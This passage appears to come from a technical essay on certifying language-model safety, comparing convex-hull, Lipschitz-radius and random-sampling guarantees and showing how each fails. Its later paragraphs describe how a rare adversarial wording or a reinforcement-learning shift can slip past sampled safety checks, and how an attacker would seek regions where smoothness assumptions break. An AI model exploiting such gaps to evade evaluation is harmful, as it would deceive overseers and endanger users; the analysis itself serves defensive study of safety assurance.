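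In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022), Bonnasse-Gahot replied that one should first straighten out the space. He trained a second network to compress the activations of a classifier's last hidden layer into a few coordinates, and most test points then lay inside the hull of the training points. But he also concluded that being inside the hull does not seem to be the relevant criterion. Balestriero and colleagues agree, since networks perform very well on images outside the hull. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) found that test images lie outside the hull but much closer to it than random data do, so a case's distance from known cases may be more informative than whether it lies inside the hull.

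The hull is the wrong test for a safety certificate. Suppose people have checked responses at positions 0 and 10 on a line and scored both 0.9, with L = 2 and a threshold of 0.5. The certificate covers everything within 0.2 of either response. It therefore covers a response at −0.1, which is outside the hull, but not one at 5, which is halfway between the two checks and could have any score under the Lipschitz condition.

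If the approved region were convex, any response lying between approved responses would also be approved. A linear probe's approved region is convex by design, because it is everything on one side of a flat boundary. There is no reason to expect the same of human verdicts. Smoothness does not guarantee convexity either, since evaluations can fall and rise again between approved points without changing faster than L permits.

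### Every case or most cases

Random sampling supports a claim about how often a model responds badly, without assuming smoothness. If a share p of the model's responses is bad, the chance that n random responses are all good is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if people check 3,000 random responses and find none bad, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 are bad. This result doesn't depend on the number of dimensions or on a choice of layer or metric.

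The reviewers have to recognise bad responses. If they miss half of the subtle errors, such as a wrong dose, the limit for those errors doubles to 1 in 500.

The conclusion limits only the rate of bad responses, so it still permits a great deal of harm. A service that gives ten million responses a day could give nearly 10,000 bad ones and stay within the limit. The limit also doesn't rule out consistent failure on a particular subject. If one request in 2,000 concerns a drug dose, the model could get every one of them wrong and the overall rate would be only 1 in 2,000. Checking a separate random sample of dose questions would solve this problem for doses, but other subjects would be covered only if someone thought to sample them separately too.

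The experiments by Fiedler and colleagues show the same problem. With the norm set too low, violations occurred in 0.86% of all runs, within the permitted 1%. For the worst function, however, they occurred in 13.4% of runs. Averaging over functions hid this risk, which matters because an engineer has only one function to deal with.

Sampling also assumes that future responses come from the same distribution as the checked ones. If that distribution changes but no response becomes more than K times as likely as before, the share of bad responses grows by at most a factor of K. With a K of 10, a limit of 0.1% becomes 1%, which may be tolerable. But reinforcement learning can multiply the probability of an overrated response by about 22,000, as in the earlier example of a policy trained on a flawed reward. The same limit would then be above 100%, so it would rule nothing out.

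The same happens when users choose their requests carefully. Suppose one wording in 100,000 makes the model give a dangerous answer. A random sample of 3,000 wordings has a 97% chance of missing it. Someone who finds the wording can use it every time and pass it on to others. The estimate from the sample was correct for ordinary users but doesn't apply to someone who has the wording.

Murali and colleagues mention scenario optimisation as an alternative that assumes less about smoothness. Its guarantees also depend on random samples, so it faces the same difficulty when somebody else chooses the points.

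A certificate covers every point within its radius, no matter who chooses the inputs. Developers cannot control what users ask, but, following SafeOpt, they could have the system release a response only if it lies within m/L of one that people have approved. This would make the coverage premise true by construction, but the system would refuse very often if responses are as widely spaced as the prompts that Nikolaou and colleagues measured. The premise about L would still be an assumption, and an attacker would look for places where it is false, such as a response giving a fatal dose that lies within the permitted distance of one giving the correct dose.
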